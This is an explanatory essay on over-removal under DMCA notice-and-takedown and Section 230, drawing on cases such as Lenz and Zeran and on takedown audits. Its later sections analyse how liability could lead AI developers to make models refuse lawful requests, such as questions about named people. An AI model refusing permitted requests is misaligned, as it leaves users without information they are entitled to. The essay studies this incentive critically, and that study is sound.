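# Over-removal under notice-and-takedown as a lesson for generative AI liability

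## How notice and takedown works, and why it can remove lawful speech

Notice and takedown is a system for dealing with unlawful material that people post online. Someone who believes a post breaks the law complains to the company that carries it, and the company removes the post to avoid liability. Lawyers use the term "intermediary" for a company that carries, hosts or links to other people's speech, such as a web host, a search engine or a social network. The best-known version of notice and takedown, which deals with copyright complaints, is in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law.

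Critics have long argued that notice and takedown produces over-removal, meaning the removal of lawful material in response to a legal complaint or the fear of one. Lawmakers and courts now have to decide when developers of generative AI should be liable for what their models write, and opponents of broad liability point to takedown as a warning. The comparison rests on an incentive whose origin is easy to see in copyright law, because the statute spells out each step.

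### One video under the DMCA

On 7 February 2007 Stephanie Lenz put a 29-second home video on YouTube. It showed her two young children dancing in the family kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what happened next in its ruling in the lawsuit that followed, *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016).

Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube every day for his songs. The assistant selected videos in which a song was recognisable and either was the focus or filled a significant part of the video. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of a copyrighted work. Whether a use qualifies depends on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The assistant decided that the song was "very much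 the focus" of Lenz's video and included it in a notice listing more than 200 videos.

Under Section 512 of Title 17 (Copyrights) of the U.S. Code, the sender of a valid notice must identify the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material, provide a signature and contact details, and state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the copyright owner, not to the claim of infringement.

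YouTube removed the video and told Lenz by email on 5 June. It was free to refuse. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, compliance with a notice is always voluntary, but a host that ignores one risks losing its safe harbour, which protects it from liability as long as it meets the statute's conditions. A host that loses the safe harbour is not liable for that reason alone, but it must defend itself under ordinary copyright law. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies, in which the companies get the safe harbour and cooperate with copyright owners, but have no duty to monitor what users post.

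Lenz objected two days later. A user's formal objection, called a counter-notice, has stricter requirements than the original notice. The user must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Lenz did not word the perjury statement properly, and her first attempt failed after Universal protested about the error. She found a lawyer who worked for free, sent a second counter-notice on 27 June, and got her video back in mid-July, after it had been down for about six weeks. After a valid counter-notice, the host must wait 10 to 14 business days and then restore the material, unless the complainant has sued the user in the meantime. Even a flawless objection therefore leaves a lawful post offline for two weeks.

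The statute also penalizes abuse through section 512(f), which makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting damage. Lenz sued Universal under this clause, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But a sender who considers fair use and sincerely believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if that belief is wrong. The court left for trial whether Universal had formed such a belief, and it did not decide whether the video was fair use. One judge, dissenting in part, would also have treated a sender who knows that he is ignorant of the truth as making a knowing misrepresentation.

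For the host, the most important clause is section 512(g), which protects it from any claim over a good-faith removal, even if the material later proves lawful. A host that stores the material for a user keeps this protection only if it notifies the user and honours valid counter-notices. A search engine that removes a link does not have to do either, because these conditions cover only stored material.

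### Why a defamation complaint works differently

If Lenz's video had accused a neighbour of theft, the neighbour could have sued Lenz, but a complaint to YouTube would have put no legal pressure on the company. Section 230, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. It also protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith. But Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so copyright complaints fall under the DMCA instead.

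Until the Fourth Circuit decided *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, it was unclear whether a complaint could make a host liable despite Section 230. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an unknown person advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack on an America Online bulletin board and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran complained the same day, but more advertisements followed, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that America Online should be liable once it had been told about the posts, just as a bookseller is liable for knowingly selling a defamatory book.

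The Fourth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that each complaint would require a rapid investigation and a legal judgment. A newspaper might manage that, but a service with millions of messages could not. Because hosts would be liable for leaving messages up but never for taking them down, they would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not the messages were defamatory. The court also recognized that anyone displeased with another person's speech could exploit this incentive, since they could "notify" the host at no cost.

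Zeran's injury was real, but the ruling left him with no claim against the company and no identified author to sue. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* criticizes the judges for finding a broad free-speech purpose in a law that Congress wrote to encourage the screening of adult content. But the court also reasoned that liability based on notice would discourage screening, because a host would then have knowledge of every problem it found.

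US law gives music publishers a takedown procedure that it denies to people who have been defamed. Much of the reason is political history, since the copyright industries struck a bargain in 1998 and defamation plaintiffs have never had one. The difference is also partly practical, because a host can usually recognise a complete copy of a film but can seldom find out whether an accusation is true. Lenz's video falls between these cases, because anyone could hear the song but lawyers argued for years about what followed from that.

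### The host's arithmetic

The incentive that the Fourth Circuit described can be put as a sum. Let *p* be the chance that a post is unlawful, *s* the chance that the complainant sues if the post stays up, *L* the loss if a court finds the host liable, and *b* the value of the post to the host, for instance in advertising. A host that cares only about money removes the post when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *b*.

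If, for illustration, *p* = 1%, *s* = 1%, *L* = $30,000 and *b* = $0.05, the expected loss from leaving the post up is 0.01 × 0.01 × $30,000, or $3. That is sixty times what the post is worth to the host, so the host is better off removing it even though it is 99% likely to be lawful. With the other figures unchanged, the host would keep the post only if the chance that it was unlawful were below 1 in 6,000.

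Two other costs also encourage the host to remove the post. The first is the cost of checking the complaint. The most the host can gain by checking is the five cents it earns if it keeps the post, and an employee paid $20 an hour uses up five cents in nine seconds. The second is the cost of defending a lawsuit, even one the host wins. If a defense costs *D* whatever the outcome, the expected cost of keeping the post becomes *s* × (*p* × *L* + *D*). The added term, *s* × *D*, is the same whether or not the post is lawful. It comes to $200 if *D* is $20,000, which is also an illustrative figure.

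| Illustrative case | Expected cost of keeping the post | Value of the post | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above, no defence costs | $3.00 | $0.05 | Remove |
| The same, with $20,000 to defend a suit | $203.00 | $0.05 | Remove |
| Suits 100 times rarer, no defence costs | $0.03 | $0.05 | Keep |
| Suits 100 times rarer, with $20,000 to defend one | $2.03 | $0.05 | Remove |
| A popular post, no defence costs | $3.00 | $10.00 | Keep |

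The answer depends on the inputs, and two of them are less favourable to the theory than the first row suggests. People with hopeless claims seldom sue, so *s* probably falls as *p* falls, which weakens the pressure to remove the most plainly lawful posts. And *b* should include the loss from users who leave a service that deletes their work, which may be large for a platform that depends on popular contributors. But the host has little reason to keep a post up when the post is worth very little to it and a lawsuit is a real possibility.

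### The bookseller who censors himself

American judges worried about this incentive long before the internet. In 1956 a Los Angeles court sentenced Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, to 30 days in jail for selling an obscene novel. He had never read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*, but a city ordinance made it a crime to possess an obscene book in a shop whether or not the owner knew what was in it.

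In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Court accepted that the Constitution did not protect obscene books. But if a bookseller could be jailed for any obscene book on his shelves, whether or not he knew what was in it, he would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. The Court called this a form of censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". By contrast, it said, the Constitution allows a state to hold grocers liable for bad food regardless of fault, even if this makes them overly cautious.

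*Smith* supports the worry about takedown without settling it. The decision covers only criminal liability with no requirement of knowledge, and the justices expressly left open what kind of knowledge would be enough. A host that has received a notice knows more than the bookseller in *Smith* did, at least about the complaint. The Court also conceded that any obscenity law for booksellers will cause some self-censorship, so the constitutional question is one of degree. It reasoned from what a sensible bookseller would do, without figures on what booksellers did, and acknowledged in a footnote that scholars doubted whether absolute liability makes people more careful at all.

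### Keller's list and what she argues from it

Daphne Keller collected such figures for the internet. She spent ten years as a lawyer at Google, where she led the legal work on web search and dealt with removal requests, and then moved to Stanford. In 2015 she posted a list of studies of over-removal on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's website, and she expanded it in 2021.

Her claim is more careful than some later uses of it. She writes that an intermediary's cheapest and safest course is to process a request without questioning it, so a company that follows the rule "if in doubt, take it down" may simply be acting as "a rational economic actor". She thinks small firms without lawyers are especially likely to do this. She says many larger companies work hard to spot bad requests but still make mistakes, because of the volume and because they do not know the facts behind most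 disputes. *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) states the theory more bluntly, attributing to providers "a rational bias towards over-removal".

Keller also acknowledges that most of the studies on the list concern copyright, and that many come from academics or advocates with an interest in protecting users' speech. She would like data from rightsholders and defamation plaintiffs, partly to measure under-removal, which happens when a company has been notified of material the law requires it to remove but doesn't take it down.

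At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, Keller (2026), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, used the evidence on DMCA takedowns to urge Congress to keep Section 230, then thirty years old. Although the DMCA has counter-notices and a penalty for false claims, she told the senators that improper claims are "extremely common, and far too often successful", and that governments have used them against critical journalism and businesses have used them against competitors. She argued that if Congress repealed Section 230, hosts would face the same pressure over defamation and every other state-law claim, with less idea of what the law required. Keller's *Internet Platforms* (2018) had made the related point that private companies cannot be expected to resolve speech questions that courts and legislatures have left unclear.

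Her best examples concern the cost of winning. Veoh and YouTube ran similar video services, faced similar copyright suits and won on nearly identical grounds. YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees, but Veoh went bankrupt fighting its suit. Vimeo, another video host, employed moderators to remove obscenity and hate speech, then spent well over a decade in court over whether those moderators had seen infringing videos and left them up. Both examples support the *D* in the arithmetic. Vimeo's case also shows that liability can discourage a host from looking at posts at all. Keller therefore predicts that after repeal some platforms would permit only the blandest material and others would stop moderating.

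Europe's Right to Be Forgotten lets individuals have certain search results about themselves removed. She cites Google's report that, of the 7.8 million web pages people asked it to delist under this right, nearly half of the claims were legally invalid. Because Google itself identified the claims as invalid, the statistic is strong evidence of bad requests but weak evidence of over-removal.

Keller's testimony does not discuss generative AI, so applying its argument to AI models is a separate step. If the argument holds there, a developer who is liable for unlawful output but loses little when its model refuses a request will make the model refuse anything that looks legally risky. Many of the refused requests would be lawful, and the model would refuse them for the same reason that YouTube removed Lenz's video.

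## What experiments and audits of takedown found

In 2004, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom tested whether internet providers would remove plainly lawful material after a complaint. Keller describes the test in her list for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The group opened accounts with ten Dutch providers and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay that was in the public domain. Using different contact details, it then sent each provider a notice claiming that the essay infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it.

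With only ten providers, the result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if the group had picked them at random. Researchers at Oxford ran an even smaller test with a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A British provider removed it without question. An American provider first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires and did not mention the age of the text.

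The most detailed test took place in India in 2011, soon after new government rules gave intermediaries 36 hours to disable unlawful material once an affected person complained. Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, describes sending flawed notices to seven prominent search engines, hosts and news sites. By his count, six of the seven over-complied. After a complaint about one reader comment on the campaign for a separate state of Telangana, a news site deleted all 15 comments under the article. A search engine received a complaint about three gambling-related websites, one of which published only papers on the mathematics of gambling. Its lawyers replied that the rules did not apply to search engines, but the company removed every page of all three sites.

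Another news site deleted a comment in favour of legal gambling, along with the seven comments below it, but defended its own article on the subject as legitimate opinion. Dara concludes that companies spend their legal effort on the material most valuable to them. This fits the incentives for removal, although the Indian rules did not cover the site's own articles.

There are two reasons to doubt the count of six. One company rejected Dara's notice, and the links may have disappeared from its search results only because another company in the sample ran its search engine. The rules also banned material "relating" to gambling without defining the term, and two of the three websites did offer online gambling, so it is unclear how much of what the search engines removed was lawful. Deleting 14 comments that nobody had complained about is harder to excuse.

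Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a remedy for over-removal in a laboratory experiment. A creator who objects to a removal can pay a deposit and appeal to an independent outside body. If the appeal succeeds, the creator gets the deposit back and the wrongful removal costs the platform money. The option to appeal discouraged blanket removal, led more creators to challenge decisions, and significantly increased the number of correctly decided cases. The result supports the idea that over-removal comes from lopsided incentives, though a laboratory experiment cannot show how strongly a real company would respond.

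### Audits of real requests

Planted complaints show that over-removal happens, but not how often in ordinary business. To estimate how often, researchers have studied real complaints, mostly from Lumen, a public archive formerly called Chilling Effects. Google and a few other companies voluntarily send Lumen the removal requests they receive.

In 2006 Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published a review of the 876 notices that the archive had collected between January 2002 and August 2005. They found significant reasons to doubt the copyright claim in 31% of the notices, such as a plausible fair-use defence or material that copyright does not protect. More than half of the notices involved disputes between competitors. According to Keller's list, Google had acted on all the notices in the sample. If so, 31% of the removals also rested on doubtful claims, though some of those claims may have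 been valid.

Ten years later, when software generated most notices, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) repeated the exercise in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They obtained 108 million requests that the archive had received from May to October 2013, and they and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 by hand. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material was not the work named in the request. In one case, the British record industry's trade body was trying to remove copies of songs by the singer Usher and listed a link to a film called *The House of Usher*. The reviewers also classed 28.4% of the requests as questionable, meaning that the request itself showed a reason for doubt. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield warn that such requests are not necessarily invalid.

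In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, most senders were individuals or small businesses, and 70.2% of the requests were questionable. One person in Sweden had sent more than half of the sample. None of her requests was a genuine copyright complaint, and most concerned written posts that she considered defamatory or abusive. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%. WILMAP's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary from Stanford's map of intermediary liability laws, gives this figure as 38%.

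| Reason for doubt | All requests, almost all to Web Search | Image Search, without the Swedish sender |
|---|---|---|
| Formal defects, mostly poor identification | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Doubts about who owns the copyright | Not listed | 6.1% |
| Questionable for any reason | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found a similar sender in 2018, when they examined requests that Google remove 9,890 web addresses on Israeli sites from its search results. Two-thirds of the requests concerned reputational harm rather than copyright, and most of those came from one abusive requester. People who feel defamed have a reason to disguise their complaint as a copyright claim, since US law provides no takedown procedure for defamation.

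Among the genuine copyright requests, however, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren found that at least 88% targeted clear infringement and only 5% targeted uses that were probably lawful. These findings are much more favourable to takedown than those of the 2016 audit, but the copyright requests that targeted clear infringement made up only about 30% of all requests in the data. Software companies also sent most of the copyright requests, and a copied program probably raises fewer fair use questions than a remix does.

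*Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) used a computer to check a much larger set of three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. At least 5.5% did not describe the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained empty requests, named the wrong site or gave addresses that no longer worked. This method can find formal errors in far more notices than a team of students could check, but it cannot judge fair use.

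### From bad requests to wrongful removals

A bad request suppresses lawful speech only if the company grants it. Google judged nearly half of the right-to-be-forgotten claims invalid, and it refuses such claims. According to Keller's list, few of the people it turns down go to a data protection agency, and when they do, the agency often agrees with Google. So a very large number of bad requests left the targeted pages in the search results. Any over-removal must be among the requests that Google granted, and we can't tell from the figures how many of those it should have refused.

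Google refuses very few copyright takedown requests. Seng cites a removal rate of 97.5% for 2011 and 2012 and more than 98% for 2015, and Microsoft's Bing reported 99.77% for late 2018. Twitter was more selective, removing material in response to 61.8% of requests in late 2013 and 74.0% in late 2015.

Google's refusal rate allows a rough estimate of how many bad requests succeeded. The audit found that 4.2% of requests targeted the wrong work. If Google refused 2.5% of requests in 2013, and every request it refused had that fault, it would still have granted 1.7% of all requests in error, or about 1.8 million in six months. But the audit's margin of error is 2.29 percentage points, so the true share of mistargeted requests could be below 2.5%, and Google could in theory have refused them all. Not every such removal would have suppressed lawful material, either. The file of *The House of Usher*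 may well have infringed someone else's copyright.

A low number of counter-notices from users is weak evidence that removals are correct, because many people never object. Jon Penney surveyed 1,296 people in 2019, and only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken.

In a 2020 survey for the French culture ministry, 13% of people who had shared other people's audio or video online said they had had an upload blocked. Of those, 58% had challenged the latest block, and 56% of the challenges succeeded, so users got about a third of the latest blocks reversed. This is the closest thing to a measured error rate in the literature, but it relies on users' own accounts. Some blocks may also have come from automatic filters rather than complaints, and a platform can restore an upload without establishing that it was lawful.

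### Why hosts comply

Urban and colleagues also interviewed companies that receive notices, 29 of them according to WILMAP. More than half still received few enough notices for people to review them. Most of the companies said they removed material even when unsure that the complaint was sound, and four said they granted every request. One, which had its own board to review borderline notices, described each refusal as "betting the company". Companies risk up to $150,000 in damages for each infringed work, while the sender of an abusive notice owes only the damage that the victim can prove.

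But the interviews also showed that some hosts resisted takedown requests. At one large company, as many as fifteen people might examine a difficult request before anyone acted on it. Hosts with loyal communities were more willing to refuse, partly because their users could leave. Their lawyers mostly said they refused because they felt obliged to combat abuse of the system, a motive that the removal calculation leaves out.

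These answers are the best evidence that fear of liability causes over-removal, but they are the companies' own explanations, and companies that want to keep their safe harbour have an interest in stressing the danger. None of these studies isolates the effect of changing the liability rule. To do that, a researcher would have to send the same requests to comparable hosts before and after a change in the law, or under two different laws. Dara sent his notices only after the Indian rules took effect. The Oxford researchers compared two countries but tested only one provider in each. Fiala and Husovec raised the cost of removing lawful material rather than lowering the penalty for leaving unlawful material up.

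Germany's experience suggests that the effect may be smaller than the theory implies, at least for large companies. A 2017 law exposed social networks to fines of up to €50 million if they mishandled complaints about certain criminal content. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed only 27.1% of the items reported under the law, Facebook 21.2% and Twitter 10.8%. A company that removed everything in doubt would probably have removed more. But these figures cover one period under one law and do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

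### The dispute over the 2016 report

The report by Urban and colleagues appeared while the U.S. Copyright Office was reviewing section 512, and defenders of copyright attacked it at once. One objection was that Google had helped pay for it. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners* points out that every reform the authors proposed would burden the people who send notices rather than the companies that receive them. The authors had disclosed the gift and stated that Google neither directed the work nor saw the results in advance, and their critic accepts this. Outsiders can check the coding because the authors offer their data on request, although many of the links have since gone dead.

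Keller's caveat that many of these researchers have an interest in protecting users' speech also applies to other studies. Bits of Freedom campaigns for digital rights, and Dara did his work on a Google Policy Fellowship. The critics have commitments too, as Madigan and Hartline (2016) wrote *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate* for George Mason University's Center for the Protection of Intellectual Property.

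Their point about the archive is stronger. Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests in the main data set, so the audit contains almost nothing about sites such as YouTube or Facebook, where users post their own material. Removing a search result also leaves the page online. Urban and colleagues had themselves warned against extending their percentages to other companies. They added that Google withholds duplicate requests and some rejected ones, so the archive probably lacks some of the worst requests.

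The Swedish sender who dominated the Image Search sample had sent thousands of requests to the service. The Nova Southeastern post argues that her dominance shows the sample was faulty and that the researchers should have drawn another, but a new random sample would almost certainly have been full of her requests too.

The critics are right that people have misused the 28.4%, which some journalists reported as the share of incorrect takedowns. More than half of it consists of requests with formal defects, such as a link to a whole page of search results instead of one file, and that page may well have been full of pirated copies. The possible fair uses include remixes and cover versions, and as Madigan and Hartline observe, none of these is automatically fair. The figure is also biased downward, because in 26% of cases the material had disappeared before reviewers could examine it, and they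 treated those requests as valid unless they saw some other fault.

Google's own removal rate of about 97% does not show that the notices were correct, because a company that never checked anything would have a similar rate. The Nova Southeastern post also contrasts this rate with the audit, as though Google had verified the notices. Madigan and Hartline use the figure more carefully, arguing that if Google complied with nearly all requests, it must have been able to find the material, so the defects in identification cannot have mattered much.

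Urban and colleagues published a detailed reply to their critics in 2017, which Keller calls very persuasive. They also revised the report that March, adding two appendices and some minor corrections.

### Unlawful material that stays up

Madigan and Hartline's broadest complaint is that the audit does not address whether takedown works against piracy. A sample of bad requests cannot show how many good requests companies ignored, or how often pirated copies came back after removal. Rightsholders' groups have tried to fill this gap by surveying creators, including in the Copyright Alliance's *512 Study* (2017) and in a Digital Media Licensing Association (DMLA) survey that drew more than 1,200 responses. These surveys record creators' experiences but cannot establish how many valid notices failed.

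The Copyright Office finished its review in 2020. Samuelson (2020) complained in *The US Copyright Office Section 512 Study* that the Office took the copyright industry's side on virtually every issue. But the Office also admitted that it had been "difficult to quantify" how far many of the concerns about takedown reflected significant problems, in a passage quoted in Haynes Boone's *Copyright Office Finds Aspects of the DMCA Unbalanced*.

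In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), researchers at Indiana University used a European Union database to measure how long illegal content stayed up on five large platforms over a year. Some of it stayed up for weeks or months. In their simulations, removing illegal content within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, but removing it after delays as long as those they had measured did not. Their figures exclude content that was never removed, because they measured the time until removal.

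For *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, researchers sent reports to the publishers affected. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts among publishers that valued detailed reports, and 12.7% among those that wanted only links. The comparison covers only channels where Telegram had not explicitly confirmed a takedown, so Telegram's overall removal rate was probably higher. Still, for the typical publisher in either group, most of the reported posts in these channels stayed up.

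Rightsholders also told Urban and colleagues that some foreign sites ignore notices because American courts cannot reach them. A site that is so unlikely to be sued has little reason to remove any material, lawful or unlawful.

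## Why liability might make AI models refuse lawful requests, and where the comparison is disputed

Suppose a user asks an AI model whether a local builder has a conviction for fraud. The model is usually right but occasionally invents a conviction. If the developer is liable for these false answers and cannot predict which answers will be false, it can protect itself by making the model refuse all questions about people's criminal records. Like a host that removes a post, the developer loses little by refusing, even though nearly all the answers would have been accurate. The result would be over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it could have met lawfully and without harm.

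In a 2023 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, the law professor Eugene Volokh predicted that suits accusing AI companies of negligent design would lead the companies to "err on the side of limiting their AIs' output", at least when it names real people. Users would then lose accurate information as well as false. He reasoned that juries might side with an injured individual against a large corporation and find even the best possible design unreasonable, and that a company would face huge legal costs whether it won or lost.

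Volokh adds a reason specific to AI. Under US law, public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. A reporter generally knows which kind of person a story is about, but a model may fail to make this distinction, so precautions meant for private individuals could also soften its answers about senators.

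*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) expects broad liability to have a similar effect. Developers might build systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all, which could conceal the truth about a sexual predator. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, warns that liability for AI search summaries could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation".

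These authors base their predictions on incentives rather than on the takedown studies. Volokh's draft had only a placeholder for a comparison with the DMCA. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead cites how hosts reacted when Congress withdrew Section 230 protection in 2018 for some content related to sex trafficking and prostitution. According to Cato, platforms responded by removing sex education and safety advice that sex workers had shared. Unlike the takedown studies, this example involves a change in the liability rule, but Cato does not measure how much lawful material disappeared. The takedown studies support the prediction about AI only to the extent that an AI company is in the same position as a host.

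### Notices about answers that do not exist yet

In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh also proposed a counterpart to takedown, which he calls notice-and-blocking. Someone who finds a model making a specific false statement about them tells the company. The company does a basic check, for instance whether a quotation appears in the newspaper the model named. If the statement fails the check, the company adds it to a list of statements to block, and a separate program compares each new answer with the list before the user sees it. The company does not have to retrain the model.

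A company that ignored such a notice would be acting with knowledge or recklessness, so even a public figure could win against it. The company would not be liable if it took reasonable steps, even if some repetitions got through. Volokh makes the argument about actual malice only "tentatively" in the abstract of the finished article, *Large Libel Models?*.

Universal's notice about the Lenz video identified one existing file, which YouTube could remove without affecting any other. A notice to an AI company concerns answers the model has not yet written, and their wording will vary. A filter that looks for exact words will miss paraphrases, while one broad enough to catch them will also block harmless mentions of the person concerned. Volokh concedes that any filter would make both kinds of error, but thinks a reasonably good one is feasible.

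A lawsuit in Delaware shows a harder problem, that the accusation itself can change. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) sets out the allegations of Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, which she had to accept as true at that stage. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot had tied him to a white supremacist, complained again in February 2024, and wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. Between 14 August and 17 October 2025, Google's models produced the 22 statements he is suing over, including claims that he had committed sexual assault, taken part in the Capitol riot and shot a man in the leg.

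Blocking the 2023 claim would not have stopped any of these, while blocking Starbuck's name would have stopped them all but also every accurate answer about him and anyone who shares his name. The judge did not know which statements the 2025 letters had identified, so the case does not show whether a narrower filter would have worked.

### What it costs to block a name

An AI company can calculate the expected loss from each option, as a host can when deciding about a post. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions about one person and 1% of the answers are defamatory. If each of those 100 answers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $50,000 loss, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 × 0.001 × $50,000, or $5,000. Blocking the person's name removes that risk but also loses the 9,900 harmless answers. A filter that stops 90% of the defamatory answers and 5% of the harmless ones reduces the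 expected loss to $500 and loses 495 harmless answers.

If a harmless answer is worth *v* to the company, the name block costs 9,900 × *v* and the filter costs $500 + 495 × *v*.

| Value of a harmless answer | Do nothing | Filter | Block the name | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $5,000 | $505 | $99 | Block the name |
| $0.10 | $5,000 | $550 | $990 | Filter |

All the figures are illustrative. The filter becomes cheaper than the name block once a harmless answer is worth more than about 5.3 cents. Making the filter more precise hardly changes this threshold. Even if the filter never stopped a harmless answer, it would still leave $500 of expected loss, five times the cost of the name block when an answer is worth one cent. The name block is attractive because of the liability that remains with the filter, and that liability depends on the legal rule.

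Under strict liability, the company pays for every defamatory answer, however careful the company was. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds its precautions unreasonable. Under notice-and-blocking, it pays only if it received a notice about the statement and then failed to take reasonable steps. The next table compares these rules, assuming that a harmless answer is worth one cent, that the filter counts as a reasonable step after a notice, and that all the defamatory answers repeat the statement in the notice.

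| Rule | Do nothing | Filter | Block the name | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5,000 | $505 | $99 | Block the name |
| Negligence, if courts always accept the filter | $5,000 | $5 | $99 | Filter |
| Negligence, if courts reject the filter half the time | $5,000 | $255 | $99 | Block the name |
| Notice-and-blocking, before a notice | $0 | $5 | $99 | Do nothing |
| Notice-and-blocking, after a notice | $5,000 | $5 | $99 | Filter |

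Volokh's worry about juries corresponds to the third row. With these figures, the company prefers the name block once the chance that a court will reject its filter exceeds about 19%. Legal costs also make the name block more attractive. If each of the ten defamatory answers that get past the filter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that the company wins at a cost of $20,000, the filter's expected cost rises by $200. The name block is then cheapest even if courts always accept the filter.

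Notice-and-blocking gives the company the least reason to refuse lawful requests. But it also gives the company no financial reason to prevent false statements before someone complains, so a person who never learns what a model says about them gets no protection.

### Where the comparison with hosts breaks down

Unlike a host, an AI company can correct the answer. YouTube could keep or remove Lenz's video, but could not sensibly rewrite it. In a 2026 case in Munich, discussed below, Google's AI summary had linked a publisher to scams. By the time of the judgment, the summary instead included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, so users got a better answer without losing anything.

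An AI company that refuses a request also disappoints the customer it is trying to serve, who can switch to a competitor, whereas a host that deletes one post disappoints only its author and perhaps a few readers. This suggests that *v* is higher for many AI answers than for an ordinary post. But few people pay for an AI model to ask about private individuals, so a company could refuse most of those questions and lose little business. The prediction is therefore more plausible for questions about named people than for requests to write software.

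Companies may also find it cheaper to warn users than to refuse them. Henderson and colleagues predicted that under a negligence rule, developers might add more boilerplate warnings instead of improving accuracy. A Georgia court has since given them a reason to do so, ruling for OpenAI in May 2025 in a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that because of OpenAI's warnings, no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed the company had been neither negligent nor malicious.

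Other differences make over-refusal more likely than over-removal, or at least harder to detect. Lenz knew her video had been removed and had a strong reason to contest the removal. When a model refuses to answer, no outside author learns that anything is missing. The user does not know what the answer would have been, or whether someone's complaint prevented it. Volokh's proposal includes no counter-notice, and no public archive like Lumen collects refusals. An overbroad filter could stay in place for years because nobody can challenge it.

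Dishonest complaints are a danger here too. Someone with a real criminal conviction could tell the company that the model had invented it. Volokh would have the company check, but a company that earns a few cents from answers about that person has the same reason as a host to skip the check and block the statement. Volokh would not require companies to investigate genuine factual disputes, such as when a person denies a credible source's allegation. That limit protects accurate reporting, but only if the company finds out that the source exists.

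Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as it did for hosts. Henderson and colleagues point out that if liability depends on what a developer knew, developers may avoid checking what their models produce.

### The case for liability

With no liability, doing nothing in the example costs the company nothing, and it has little financial reason to stop the 100 false accusations beyond protecting its reputation. Volokh, who says he is "not a cheerleader" for American tort law, thinks existing legal principles support some liability. Other industries pay for the injuries their products cause, and the threat of paying pushes them towards safer designs. He acknowledges the objections that a damaged reputation is less serious than a car crash and that start-ups may be unable to afford lawyers or insurance. He calls negligence liability for AI defamation "a hard call".

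Volokh is firmer on notice-based liability. A newspaper reporter who hears from the subject of a story that an accusation is false cannot ignore it, and a bookshop can be liable once it learns that a book is defamatory. AI companies have more control over their models than a bookshop has over its books, and they already filter other kinds of output. Volokh argues that a company whose model can pass a bar exam should have to prove that it cannot block a known falsehood.

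In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, which is that an AI answer can be a useful first stab at a user's research. John Goldberg explains in a review for the law website Jotwell that Volokh rejects a broad legal privilege based on this argument because users often do not treat AI answers with enough caution.

Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. A person who lost a job because an employer read a false AI answer would have a strong claim, but most people will not know who saw the falsehood and will struggle to prove that it harmed them. If so, the estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 loss may be too high for a typical private individual, and companies have less reason to refuse requests. Businesses may find it easier to prove their losses. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability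 in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that the company Wolf River can point to contracts that customers terminated after false AI statements about it.

### Section 230 and AI output in American courts

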